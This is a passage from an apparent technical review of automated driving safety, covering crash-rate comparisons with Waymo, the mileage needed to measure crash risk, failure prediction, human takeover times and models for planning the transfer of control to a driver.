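| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Causing a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

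*Figures from Teoh and colleagues, excluding motorways. The rows overlap, and the two rear-end rows cover two-vehicle crashes only.*

Waymo's advantage varies a lot by type of crash. Its cars ran into the car in front 91% less often than people did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, but the interval for that estimate includes no difference, so the result could be due to chance. There were only three crashes with cyclists, too few to support a conclusion. The advantage also varies by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

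Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the coders would have to be badly wrong to reverse the overall result. They counted 64 of the sample's 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars as reportable. For Waymo to match the human rate, about 203 would have to be reportable.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS stands for "automated driving system"), found a similar pattern without using mileage. Jang compared the mix of crash types in company reports with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes. This method can't show who crashes more often, but it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. The share of crashes in which one car turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions used. For single-vehicle crashes, the share was 0.19 to 0.56 times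 as large. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the other car about once for every eight times it was hit.

Both studies depend on descriptions written by the companies. Jang had a language model read them and checked its answers against the recorded points of contact. The model agreed with the records on only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the automated car had hit the other vehicle, so Jang used the records for the rear-end result. Teoh and colleagues decided who hit whom by reading the descriptions, so the companies' wording may have influenced the 0.09 ratio in their table. That ratio is also based on only two crashes.

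### Why the result does not transfer to a car that changes drivers

Waymo's cars in this comparison had nobody on board to take over, so the 68% figure doesn't measure $q$, the risk of the handoff. It also applies only to one company's Level 4 system on city streets. The Level 2 cars that people can buy have different risks. IIHS notes that supervising them is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

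The rules for counting crashes would also have to change. Teoh and colleagues counted a crash as automated if a human supervisor had taken control just before impact to try to avoid it, which is reasonable when judging the automated system. In a car that changes drivers, the same crash might count towards $p_M$ because the software got into trouble, towards $p_H$ because the person steered badly, or towards $q$ because the person had no time to understand the situation. A designer who counts it in both $p_M$ and $q$ will overestimate the danger of takeovers.

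A driver with a lower average crash rate can also be more likely to crash in fog. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of miles are foggy, and that in fog the automated driver has 30 crashes per million miles while people have 10. If their rates in clear air are 0.99 and 4, their averages are 1.28 and 4.06, the same as in the study. A manager that relied on those averages would leave the automated driver in control in fog, where it crashes three times as often as a person.

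Of Waymo's crashes, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may drive worse in the dark, or they may do more of their driving at night. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody publishes mileage by weather or light.

Some evidence suggests that the comparison reverses in certain conditions. Jang describes a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, who matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted cars with about 35,000 crashes of ordinary cars in similar circumstances. The automated and assisted cars did better in most situations, but had 5.25 times as many crashes at dawn and dusk and 1.98 times as many when turning. Many of those cars had a person supervising, so the figures do not describe an automated driver alone. The result for turning seems to conflict with Jang's, although one study measured the odds of a crash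 and the other the mix of crash types.

The human average is just as hard to estimate. Teoh and colleagues report that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.33 in Phoenix. Waymo's safety page lists human rates of 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo raises its human figures because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Applying the same adjustment to the figures from Teoh and colleagues removes the difference in Phoenix, but Waymo's San Francisco figure is still about 3.6 times as high. Geography is probably the main reason, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. If the human crash rate in San Francisco depends this much on which streets are included, a city average is a poor estimate of the risk on one road in fog.

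### How many miles it takes to measure a crash rate

A manufacturer could try to measure the risk in each condition separately, but crashes are so rare that this would take an enormous amount of driving. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe.

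Let $F$ be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is $(1-F)^n$. The cars have driven far enough when this chance would be only 5% for a fleet exactly as dangerous as people:

$$(1-F)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}.$$

With $F = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$, $n$ is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

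If one death occurs during testing, the distance needed to show that the death rate is below a limit rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires driving until about 96 deaths have occurred, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

The benchmark has changed little since 2013. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) estimates the 2025 rate at 1.10, and NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. At 0.99, the distance is about 303 million miles.

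By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. That total alone doesn't show that its cars cause fewer deaths. The calculation requires miles without any deaths, and Waymo's main table combines deaths with serious injuries. The national death rate also includes motorways and country roads, and Waymo has changed its software, so no single version drove all those miles. Waymo does report 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than its human benchmark, a difference large enough to detect well before there are enough miles to compare deaths alone.

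Ordinary crashes are much more common than deaths, but the manager needs a rate for each condition. In the fog example, the automated driver has 4 crashes per million km and the person has 2. Estimating each rate to within 20% would take 24 million km of fog for the automated driver and 48 million km for the person. A fleet might eventually cover that distance, but one person driving 20,000 km a year, all of it in fog, would need 2,400 years.

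Even then, the break-even estimate would be rough. With an error of up to 20% in each rate, the difference between the drivers could plausibly be 1.1 to 2.9 crashes per million kilometres, which would put the break-even distance between 1.7 and 4.5 km. A manager therefore can't estimate a particular person's risk in fog from that person's crashes. It has to combine data from other people and similar conditions, or measure something that happens more often.

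### Near misses and other substitutes

Near misses are one such measure, and using them could save a lot of driving. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016), a simulation study, tested a model of an automated car as other cars changed lanes, using recordings of real drivers to model the other cars' behaviour. Estimating the crash rate by ordinary simulated driving would have taken 47.1 million miles. Estimating the rate of conflicts, the study's term for near misses, would have taken 45,300 miles, about a thousandth of the distance.

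The researchers reduced both distances further with a technique called *importance sampling*. The simulation produces dangerous lane changes far more often than real traffic does, then gives each one less weight to compensate. If it makes a certain kind of lane change 1,000 times too common, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. This reduced the distance to 4,020 miles for crashes and 16.4 miles for near misses. These shorter distances give valid estimates only if the simulated drivers change lanes as real drivers do, because a danger missing from the model never appears in the simulation.

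Near misses can also be misleading when the two drivers have different styles. Suppose a person has one crash for every 1,000 near misses. The automated driver, which reacts faster and leaves smaller gaps, has three times as many near misses but only one crash for every 5,000. A manager that counts near misses will rate the automated driver as three times as dangerous, although it crashes 40% less often. Counting near misses can also understate the danger. An automated driver that fails to detect a stopped lorry may drive into it without braking or swerving, so the problem may produce no near misses before the crash.

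To correct for this, a designer would have to know the ratio of crashes to near misses for each driver in each condition. Measuring that ratio requires counting crashes, but the purpose of using near misses was to avoid having to count crashes.

Minor crashes can also substitute for serious ones. People have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles are enough to show a rate at least as low. But minor crashes may not predict serious ones equally well for human and automated drivers. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than its human benchmark, but 95% fewer with a serious or fatal injury.

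Injury counts can also mislead because driverless cars are often empty. Among the more serious crashes that Jang studied, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang considered only driverless cars with someone inside, the figure rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Empty cars are a safety benefit for a taxi company, but when a manager chooses between the human and the automated system, at least one person is always on board.

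### Predicting when the automated driver will fail

Crash records, near misses and simulations can provide a starting estimate of crash risk for a type of road and weather. To adjust the estimate from moment to moment, the manager needs signs that the automated driver is about to get into trouble.

An early approach compared the software with people. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) introduced *scene drivability*, a score for how well a particular automated driver can handle a particular scene. The researchers had a driving model predict manoeuvres for scenes in which people had driven, and they marked a scene as hard to drive if the model's predictions differed from what the person did. They then trained a separate recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence of inputs over time, to predict these differences. They reported that the network could learn the scores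 and that its predictions could make automated cars safer. They believed this was the first attempt to predict the failures of automated driving models.

This method doesn't need crash data, since every recorded journey provides examples. However, a difference from a human driver isn't always a mistake. A scene scores poorly if the person passes an obstacle on the left and the software would have passed it safely on the right, yet it scores well if both would have driven too fast in fog. The score also applies to only one version of the software, so an update can make it out of date.

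Other signs come from within the automated driver. A program can check whether the camera images look unlike anything in the training data, as they might in dense fog, or whether the planned path keeps changing from one moment to the next. It can also run several copies of the same network, trained slightly differently, and measure how much their outputs differ. Each check can miss a failure or raise a false alarm. An unusual image may be harmless, a steady path can be wrong, and networks with similar training may all fail to detect the same lorry.

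A failure predictor will usually give mostly false alarms, because failures are rare. Suppose the automated driver fails in one kilometre out of 10,000, and the predictor detects 90% of failures but also gives an alarm in one out of every 1,000 kilometres without one. Over 10,000 km there will be about 11 alarms, of which 10 are false. The chance of a failure after an alarm is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.001 \times 0.9999} \approx 8\%.$$

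An alarm that is probably false can still be very useful. The alarm raises the estimated chance of failure from 0.01% to 8%, more than 800 times higher. If one failure in 100 leads to a crash, the automated driver's risk over the next kilometre is over 800 in a million. In the earlier example, a takeover followed by a kilometre of human driving had a risk of 7 in a million, so a takeover would be worthwhile, provided the person is able to drive. But someone who has had ten false alarms may respond slowly to the eleventh, which would make $q$ higher than the manager assumes.

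The alarm also has to come early enough for the person to take over. At 130 km/h a car travels 36 metres every second, so a warning two seconds before a failure leaves the person 72 metres to look up and take the wheel. A predictor that detects every failure half a second ahead could help the car brake, but its warning would come too late for a takeover. Detection rates are therefore hard to interpret without the false alarm rate and the warning time.

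Many crashes also involve no failure that such a program could predict. The Waymo car had stopped before 28 of the 64 crashes, and Teoh and colleagues judged that it was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64. When someone runs into a car waiting at a red light, changing that car's driver a few seconds earlier would probably make no difference. These crashes belong in the automated driver's overall crash rate, but they shouldn't count much in favour of a takeover.

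### Estimating the risk of the person in the seat

The human benchmark is an average over everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. According to US government figures that Kalra and Paddock cite, alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Without the crashes involving alcohol, the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would fall to roughly 0.64, and an automated car would need to drive about 466 million miles without a death to show that it matched that rate. These two estimates are rough, because alcohol does not cause every crash in which it is a factor. A sober, attentive person may be much safer than the average driver, and a drunk person much more dangerous.

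In some of its other research, Waymo benchmarks its software against a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. The company says it can't easily produce a crash rate for such a driver, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

The same gap makes it hard to estimate how much fatigue, alcohol or distraction increases the risk. If $s$ is the share of crashes in which the driver was drowsy and $m$ is the share of miles that drowsy people drive, the risk multiplier is

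$$M = \frac{s/(1-s)}{m/(1-m)}.$$

Both shares are uncertain. Kalra and Paddock's figures put $s$ at 2.5% for fatal crashes. Walford (2026), in *61% of Drivers Has Driven While Drowsy, NSF Finds*, cites an AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimate of 20%, eight times as high. One likely reason is that police can test for alcohol after a crash but not for tiredness. If drowsy people drive 5% of all miles, the higher estimate gives a multiplier of 4.8 and the lower gives 0.5, which would mean drowsiness makes people safer. If they drive 2% of all miles, the multipliers are 12 and 1.3.

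*Naturalistic driving studies* can give better estimates. Researchers install cameras and sensors in people's own cars and record months of ordinary driving. They then compare how often drivers were drowsy or distracted just before a crash with how often they were at randomly chosen moments. Both shares come from the same recordings, so researchers don't need police reports. However, even a large study records few serious crashes, so researchers may have to include minor crashes and near misses, which have the weaknesses already described. Teoh and colleagues add that the data are not widely available and cover only certain places and periods.

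A manager could use the multiplier by replacing $p_H$ with $Mp_0$, where $p_0$ is the risk of an alert person in the same conditions. The break-even rule then becomes

$$n(p_M - Mp_0) > q.$$

In the fog example, $p_M$ is 4 and $p_0$ is 2, so a person with a multiplier of 2 or above should not take over for any distance. The manager therefore doesn't always need a precise estimate. If its estimate shows only that the person's multiplier is at least 3, the decision here is the same whether the true value is 4 or 12.

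The system needs information about the person's state, and asking them may not be enough. In the National Sleep Foundation survey that Walford describes, 61% of US drivers had driven while drowsy at least once, and about 40% did not recognise basic warning signs such as frequent blinking, nodding and drifting out of the lane. (Sponsors of the foundation's campaign include Waymo and Zoox, which both run driverless cars.) Camera systems can monitor drivers for those signs, but 62% of respondents worried about misuse of the data.

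Multiplying the effects together is also risky. If alcohol made a crash five times as likely and fatigue three times, the figure for a tired, drunk driver could be higher or lower than fifteen, and few recorded drivers are in both states. These multipliers describe people who were already driving, so they don't include the loss of readiness after a period of automated driving.

### The missing outcome

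Cars that switch between a human and an automated driver will produce records, but these can't easily be used to compare the drivers directly because each record contains the result for only one of them. If the person took over in fog and arrived safely, nobody knows whether the automated driver would have done so too. Nor does anybody know whether a crash by the person was an *avoidable collision*, one that would not have happened if the manager had chosen the other driver.

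This matters most when one driver does most of the difficult driving. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million km in clear air and 10 million km in very dense fog, with the same invented crash risks as earlier. In clear air, the automated driver has 1 crash per million kilometres and the person has 2. In very dense fog, the automated driver has 40 and the person has 30. The cars usually ask the person to take over in dense fog, so the person drives 90% of the foggy kilometres and only 10% of the clear ones.

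| | Automated driver | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 90 crashes in 90 million km | 20 crashes in 10 million km |
| Very dense fog | 40 crashes in 1 million km | 270 crashes in 9 million km |
| Total | 130 crashes in 91 million km | 290 crashes in 19 million km |
| Crashes per million km | 1.4 | 15.3 |

In the totals, the person appears more than ten times as dangerous as the automated system. A manager that learned from these totals would stop requesting takeovers in fog, even though the person is the safer driver there.

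The simplest remedy is to compare the drivers within each condition and then calculate how many crashes each would have if it drove the whole distance. The automated driver would have 100 crashes in clear air and 400 in fog, while the person would have 200 and 300. Each total is 500, or 4.5 per million kilometres, so the two drivers are equally safe on average. If the automated driver drove all the clear kilometres and the person drove all the foggy ones, there would be 400 crashes, plus any caused by handoffs.

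This works only if the records include whatever made driving harder at some moments. For example, people might take over when they notice ice that the sensors can't detect. If the records leave out the ice, the person will look worse than the automated driver on what seems to be the same road. More data with the same gap will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

Another remedy is to weight each crash by how unlikely this driver was to be in control. The automated driver drove a tenth of the foggy kilometres, so each of its 40 crashes there counts as ten, which again gives 400. This is useful when there are too many conditions to compare one by one, but both drivers must have done some driving in each condition. If the automated driver had driven only 10,000 of the 10 million foggy kilometres, it would be expected to have 0.4 crashes. Two times out of three it would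 have none and appear perfectly safe, and otherwise each crash would count as 1,000. If the car always handed over to the human in dense fog, we could not use weighting to estimate how well the automated driver would have done there.

A manufacturer could choose between the two drivers at random so that both get some experience. This also keeps hidden causes such as ice from biasing the comparison, because each driver is equally likely to be chosen on icy roads. But if the automated driver has 40 crashes per million kilometres in very dense fog and the person has 30, each would need to drive at least 2.7 million km in such fog to distinguish the two rates with any confidence. Over that distance, the automated driver would be expected to have 27 more crashes than the person. Random choice is easier to defend when the estimated risks are nearly equal, but then it takes even more driving to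 find out which is lower.

The last option is to simulate the missing outcome. After a test driver intervenes, developers can analyse whether the car would have crashed without the intervention, as Kalra and Paddock describe. The software can drive the same scene again in simulation, but the other simulated cars must react to movements that never happened. A person can't repeat the moment without already knowing about the danger, so a model has to take their place. A model of an attentive driver, like Waymo's, would poorly represent someone who had been reading for ten minutes.

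Without such a simulation, the number of avoidable collisions is uncertain even if both drivers' crash rates are known exactly. If the automated driver would have 400 crashes in the dense fog and the person 300, the person would avoid at least 100 of the automated driver's crashes, but might avoid all 400 and have 300 in other places. Letting the person drive reduces the total by 100 either way. But if the two drivers would crash in different places, a manager that could predict those places might prevent nearly all the crashes by switching between drivers.

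## How people perform when control returns to them

The risk of a takeover, the $q$ in the break-even rule, depends on what a person does in the seconds after the car's request. They notice the alert, look up, find the wheel and pedals, work out what is happening on the road, and then brake or steer. Researchers usually measure the time from the request to that first braking or steering action and call it the *takeover time*. People can take longer than this to drive as well as before, because someone who has just pressed the brake may still not know whether there is a car beside them.

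### From the request to the first action

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, timed how long drivers took to regain control in a BMW driving simulator. In the main group, 32 BMW employees rode in a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h while doing a visually demanding task on a screen. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they didn't need to watch the road unless it requested a takeover. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a crash straight ahead, and a tone and a dashboard icon immediately signalled a takeover request. The crash was 5 seconds away for half the participants and 7 seconds away for the rest. Another 17 people drove the same route manually, with no warning tone.

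People with 5 seconds of lead time first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27. Those with 7 seconds braked after 3.10 seconds and steered after 3.65. The researchers ignored steering below 2 degrees and braking below 10% of the pedal's travel, since these small movements only steady the car. Gold and Bengler, in a 2014 paper that used the same two lead times, also timed the earlier steps. People first looked at the road after 0.7 or 0.9 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.5 or 1.8. These results suggest that people with 5 seconds had about half a second between touching the wheel and braking, and little more than a second between first looking at the road and braking.

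At 120 km/h, a car covers 33 metres every second. A driver who gets 5 seconds of lead time and brakes after 2.06 seconds has about 98 metres left, and must slow down at 5.7 m/s² to stop in time. A driver who gets 7 seconds and brakes after 3.10 has 130 metres left and needs only 4.3 m/s². The longer lead time allowed a gentler stop, even though people used about half of the two extra seconds before touching the brake.

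### Driving after the first action

Gold and colleagues judged driving quality by the highest acceleration each person produced while braking or swerving. Harder manoeuvres bring the tyres closer to the limit of their grip and give following drivers less time to react.

| | 5 s, after automated driving | 5 s, driving manually | 7 s, after automated driving | 7 s, driving manually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
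| People analysed | 15 | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| Average peak acceleration (m/s²) | 6.81 | 2.89 | 5.67 | 1.78 |
| Standard deviation | 3.29 | 1.52 | 3.94 | 0.46 |

People who had to take over manoeuvred two to three times as hard as those who had been driving all along. Lack of time doesn't fully explain this. After their first action, people given 7 seconds to take over had slightly more time left than manual drivers given 5 seconds, yet their peak acceleration was about twice as high. The manual drivers already knew what was around them, while the others had to find out while manoeuvring.

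Only a minority of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. The middle lane was always empty, but Gold and colleagues point out that a car in the blind spot could have led to a collision in either automated group. Three people in the 5-second group were so overwhelmed that they stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder. They could have moved into the free lane instead.

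The experiment provides stronger evidence that automated driving worsens the response than that 7 seconds is better than 5. The difference in peak acceleration between the two automated groups could easily be due to chance. The manual groups were also very small. One manual driver in the 5-second group changed course 3.7 seconds before the crash came into view. Excluding that driver, the group's average time to first action was 1.23 seconds, based on four people.

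A very short lead time has a clearer effect. iMotions, a vendor of biosensor software, summarizes an experiment in which people watched a video while the car drove, then had to take over before a road hazard. Few of those given 2 seconds' notice got past it safely, while most of those given 5 or 8 seconds did.

### Takeovers without a deadline

A car approaching a motorway exit can request a takeover long before it needs one. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied this situation with 26 drivers in a simulator. The drivers read a newspaper or monitored the system, then took over when prompted, with no hazard ahead. They took much longer to do so than people in earlier studies, and their times varied more when they had been reading.

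Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At the 70 mph used in the simulation, a car travels about 60 metres in the shortest of those times and 800 metres in the longest. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the researchers concluded designers should plan for the whole range of times rather than the average.

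A person who takes 25 seconds when nothing is urgent might take far less in an emergency. Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed 25 earlier studies, and at the most common lead times in them, people took longer to respond when they had more time. With lead times of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, they took over after an average of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds, which was between 38% and 51% of the time they had. Other experiments fit this pattern. In one, people braked 0.87 seconds after a red stop sign appeared, and in another they took an average of 19.8 seconds when the car displayed a 60-second countdown.

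Takeover time therefore reflects both how fast people can respond and how fast they think they need to, which makes it hard for a manager to apply times from one situation to another. Data from planned motorway exits would make a person look too slow for an emergency they could handle. If the data came from emergencies instead, they would suggest that 5 seconds is plenty but give little information about how well someone drives after such a rushed takeover.

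### What makes people slower

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. They first compared conditions within the same study, such as takeovers with and without a phone, because a controlled comparison can show cause and effect. They then looked for patterns across all the studies, and finally fitted a statistical model to both kinds of data.

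All three methods gave similar results. People took over faster in more urgent situations and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request or none at all. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing something else that needed their eyes. Age had no consistent effect.

Zhang and colleagues note that complex traffic affected takeover times in two earlier studies but not in a third. In a model built from six simulator experiments, takeover times depended on lead time, traffic density and practice, while age and the demands of the other task made little difference. The result for the other task seems to conflict with the meta-analysis, but it may not apply to other situations because all six experiments used the same scenario, in which two crashed vehicles blocked the lane.

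Giving drivers more time probably improves their driving as well as delaying their first action, but the meta-analysis isn't evidence of better driving. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, says it found better performance at longer lead times. But Martens and Zhang, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, state in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that it covered the time taken and not the quality of the takeover. The support comes from smaller reviews. Radlmayr and Bengler summarised eleven studies and concluded that less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, while Walch and colleagues reviewed 17 and considered 10 seconds adequate.

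Sleepiness is particularly hard to study in short experiments. Gold and colleagues requested a takeover after about 14 minutes, but a driver may become sleepy over several hours on a motorway at night. A sleepy driver can also be facing the road with both hands free, so what slows a distracted driver, such as holding a device, may be absent.

### The slow responses behind an average

Most published takeover times are averages, but crashes are likely to involve the slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang make this point about their own meta-analysis, describing collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

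The data allow a rough estimate of how slow the slowest people are. Zhang and colleagues used 14 studies that reported both figures to estimate that the mean takeover time is 1.123 times the median. The mean is higher because a few people take very long. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for reaction times, this ratio determines the spread:

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2} = 1.123, \qquad \sigma \approx 0.48.$$

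Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the takeover time. If the mean is 3 seconds, the median is 2.7 seconds, but one person in 20 takes longer than 5.9 seconds and one in 100 takes longer than 8.2. With a lead time of 7 seconds, about 2.3% of people would take over too late.

That is 23,000 late responses in a million takeovers. In the earlier fog example, takeovers caused 5 crashes per million. Even if every on-time takeover were safe, the car would have to handle all but one in 4,600 of the late ones safely to match that rate. So a low $q$ depends heavily on what the car does when the person doesn't respond in time.

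The 2.3% figure is only an illustration. People hurry when they can see a hazard, which would make late responses rarer, but a few sleeping drivers would make them more common. Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times vary more in conditions where the average is longer, so phone use that adds a second to the average may add several seconds for the slowest drivers.

### From simulators to roads

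Almost all the studies in the meta-analysis used driving simulators, which can make people either slower or faster than they would be on a road. People may respond with less urgency because a simulator crash doesn't hurt anyone. But they may also respond faster because they know they are being tested and have often practised a takeover minutes earlier. A car owner's first takeover request in fog may come months after their last request of any kind. Since practice shortens takeover times, the simulator studies may underestimate how long that owner would take.

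Gold and colleagues warn that their accelerations for braking and swerving come from a simulation and may differ from those in a real car. A driver who feels a real car begin to slide may ease off the brake or panic.

Comparisons between conditions in a simulator probably transfer to real roads better than exact times do. Having to put down a tablet should delay a takeover on a real road too, though perhaps by a different number of seconds. The exact time still matters for a manager, because if real drivers need one second more than people in the simulator, the warning must come 36 metres earlier at 130 km/h.

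### When the car starts tailgating without warning

In these experiments, the car usually detected the problem and requested a takeover. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the car may not do this in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*. Their simulated Level 3 car followed another vehicle at 35 to 38 mph and normally kept a safety distance of more than 7 seconds. At a random moment two to four minutes into each drive, the researchers cut this distance to 3.5 seconds. When the vehicle ahead slowed down, for instance at an intersection, the car got too close.

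Each participant did four drives in a varying order, with and without a warning and in light and heavy traffic. The warning, "Warning: Please Brake", appeared on the screen when the time to collision fell below 5 seconds. In the drives without it, drivers had to notice the problem themselves. If they didn't intervene, the car kept trying to follow 3.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. Of the 72 volunteers, 50 had valid data. They were 19 to 39 years old.

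After each drive, people rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the system, how much they agreed with its decisions and how trustworthy it was.

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 4.96 | 3.89 |
| Heavy traffic | 4.35 | 3.89 |

The lower ratings without a warning suggest that many people noticed something was wrong, but they don't show when. People gave their ratings after the drive, which could end in a collision, so some may have realised only when they crashed. The change could also be hard to see. If the 3.5 seconds is the time gap between the vehicles, the car was still about 55 metres behind the one in front, which few people would call tailgating.

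UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* reports collision probabilities from the same project of 6% with a timely warning and up to 52% without one. Heavy traffic raised mental workload and often outweighed the benefit of the warning. UC Davis cites a review draft for these results, so they may change.

The people in this study had some advantages over ordinary drivers. They had seen in training how the car normally kept its distance, they had no other task, and after the first drive they had reason to expect the problem, because the car began following too closely in every drive. If the figure of 52% holds up, even drivers in these favourable conditions often failed to prevent a crash. An ordinary driver who was reading the news would probably do worse. The result also shows how much $q$ depends on the car's ability to detect its own problem,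 since the same person may be a reasonable fallback only when the car warns them.

### Estimating readiness before the request

Asking people whether they are ready to drive may be as unreliable as asking whether they are drowsy. At the start of the tailgating study, 90% of participants agreed at least slightly that they could resume control if needed. By the end, the share who strongly agreed had fallen from 38% to 28%.

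Cars can monitor physical signs of readiness. A camera can track where the person is looking and how long ago they last looked at the road. Cameras and pressure sensors can show whether the seat is reclined, where the person's hands and feet are, and whether they are holding something. Heart rate, skin conductance and blinking may indicate stress or sleepiness. Each sign relates to a different part of the takeover. For example, a person with a hand on the wheel can start steering sooner but may not have seen the lorry ahead.

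Gaze is informative because people's knowledge of the road goes out of date when they look away. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) presents a computer model of this process. The simulated driver becomes less certain about the road while glancing at a screen, and looks back when doing so becomes more valuable than continuing with the task. When lane-centring is on, the simulated driver tolerates more uncertainty, so the glances get longer. The model captured how lane assistance affected glances in recordings of people driving on real roads. These drivers still had to supervise the car, so the study doesn't measure takeovers, but it suggests that assistance can make people less ready to take control even when they remain responsible for watching the road.

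To predict how well someone will take over from such signs, researchers record people before many takeovers and label each takeover as good or bad. They might label it bad if the person reacted too late or braked too hard. A program then learns which combinations of gaze, posture and physiology come before bad takeovers. If the labels are based only on reaction times, the program may predict a good takeover from someone who will brake quickly but then swerve into another car.

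Accuracy alone can make a predictor look better than it is. Suppose that 10% of people are not ready to take over. A program that always answers "ready" will be right 90% of the time but will detect none of them. A less accurate program may be far more useful if it detects many of the people who are not ready.

| | Tested on people in the training data | Tested on new people |
|---|---|---|
| Unready people detected | 70% | 50% |
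| Ready people wrongly flagged | 10% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 77% |
| Share of flagged people who are unready | 44% | 22% |

The second column shows how performance can fall with people who weren't in the program's training data. A heart rate that is normal at rest for one person may be a sign of stress in another, and glasses or an unusual way of sitting can make camera measurements less accurate. If recordings of the same person appear in both the training and test data, the program can score well by learning that person's habits. Researchers avoid this by keeping all the recordings of some people out of training and testing only on those people. A dataset of 10,000 clips from 26 drivers still covers only 26 people, so the number of people then matters more than the number of recordings.

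A carmaker might improve the result by having the program learn what is normal for each owner, but this takes time and won't help when someone else borrows the car. Bad takeovers are also rare, so the program would mostly learn how the owner looks when takeovers go well.

The manager can estimate the chance that a driver will respond late, rather than classify the driver as ready or unready. Suppose 90% of drivers are alert and have a 1% chance of responding late, while the other 10% are drowsy and have a 50% chance. Without sensors, the manager has to use the average, 5.9%. If camera data raise the estimated probability that a particular driver is drowsy from 10% to 60%, the chance of a late response rises to 30.4%, and the manager can request the takeover earlier or prepare to stop.

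### Planning for a person who may not respond

The car can also learn about the person from how they react to its request. *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) proposed a planner that does this. It treats a takeover as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the person's condition is hidden and the car chooses what to do second by second. *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (Wray, 2019) describes the full model.

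The state contains the time left, the person's condition, the car's last message and how long ago the car sent it. Three final states represent a transfer that succeeded, failed or was called off. Each second before then, the car can send a message, wait or call off the transfer. Messages might include a blinking light or a continuous alarm, which is more effective but more annoying. Sensors such as an eye tracker provide uncertain evidence about the person.

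The designer has to supply three sets of probabilities. $P_h$ describes how a message changes the person's condition, $P_c$ is the chance that control changes hands in the next second, and $P_o$ is the chance of each sensor reading for a person in a given condition. If $b(h)$ is the current probability that the person is in condition $h$, and control hasn't yet changed hands, the updated probability of condition $h'$ after message $m$ and sensor reading $o$ is

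$$b'(h') \propto P_o(o \mid h') \sum_h \big(1 - P_c(h,m,t)\big)\, P_h(h' \mid h,m,t)\, b(h),$$

where $t$ is the time since the message and $\propto$ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1.

For example, suppose the car starts with a 50% chance that the person is distracted, which is how the model begins when there are only two conditions. After a chime, an attentive person has a 40% chance of taking over within a second, and a distracted person has a 5% chance. If the person doesn't take over in that second, the probability that they are distracted rises to 61%, even without a camera. If an eye tracker then reads "looking down", which is eight times as likely for a distracted person, the probability rises to 93%. (These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the person's condition doesn't change during that second.) The car can now use the alarm, which would have been needlessly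 unpleasant for someone who was about to respond.

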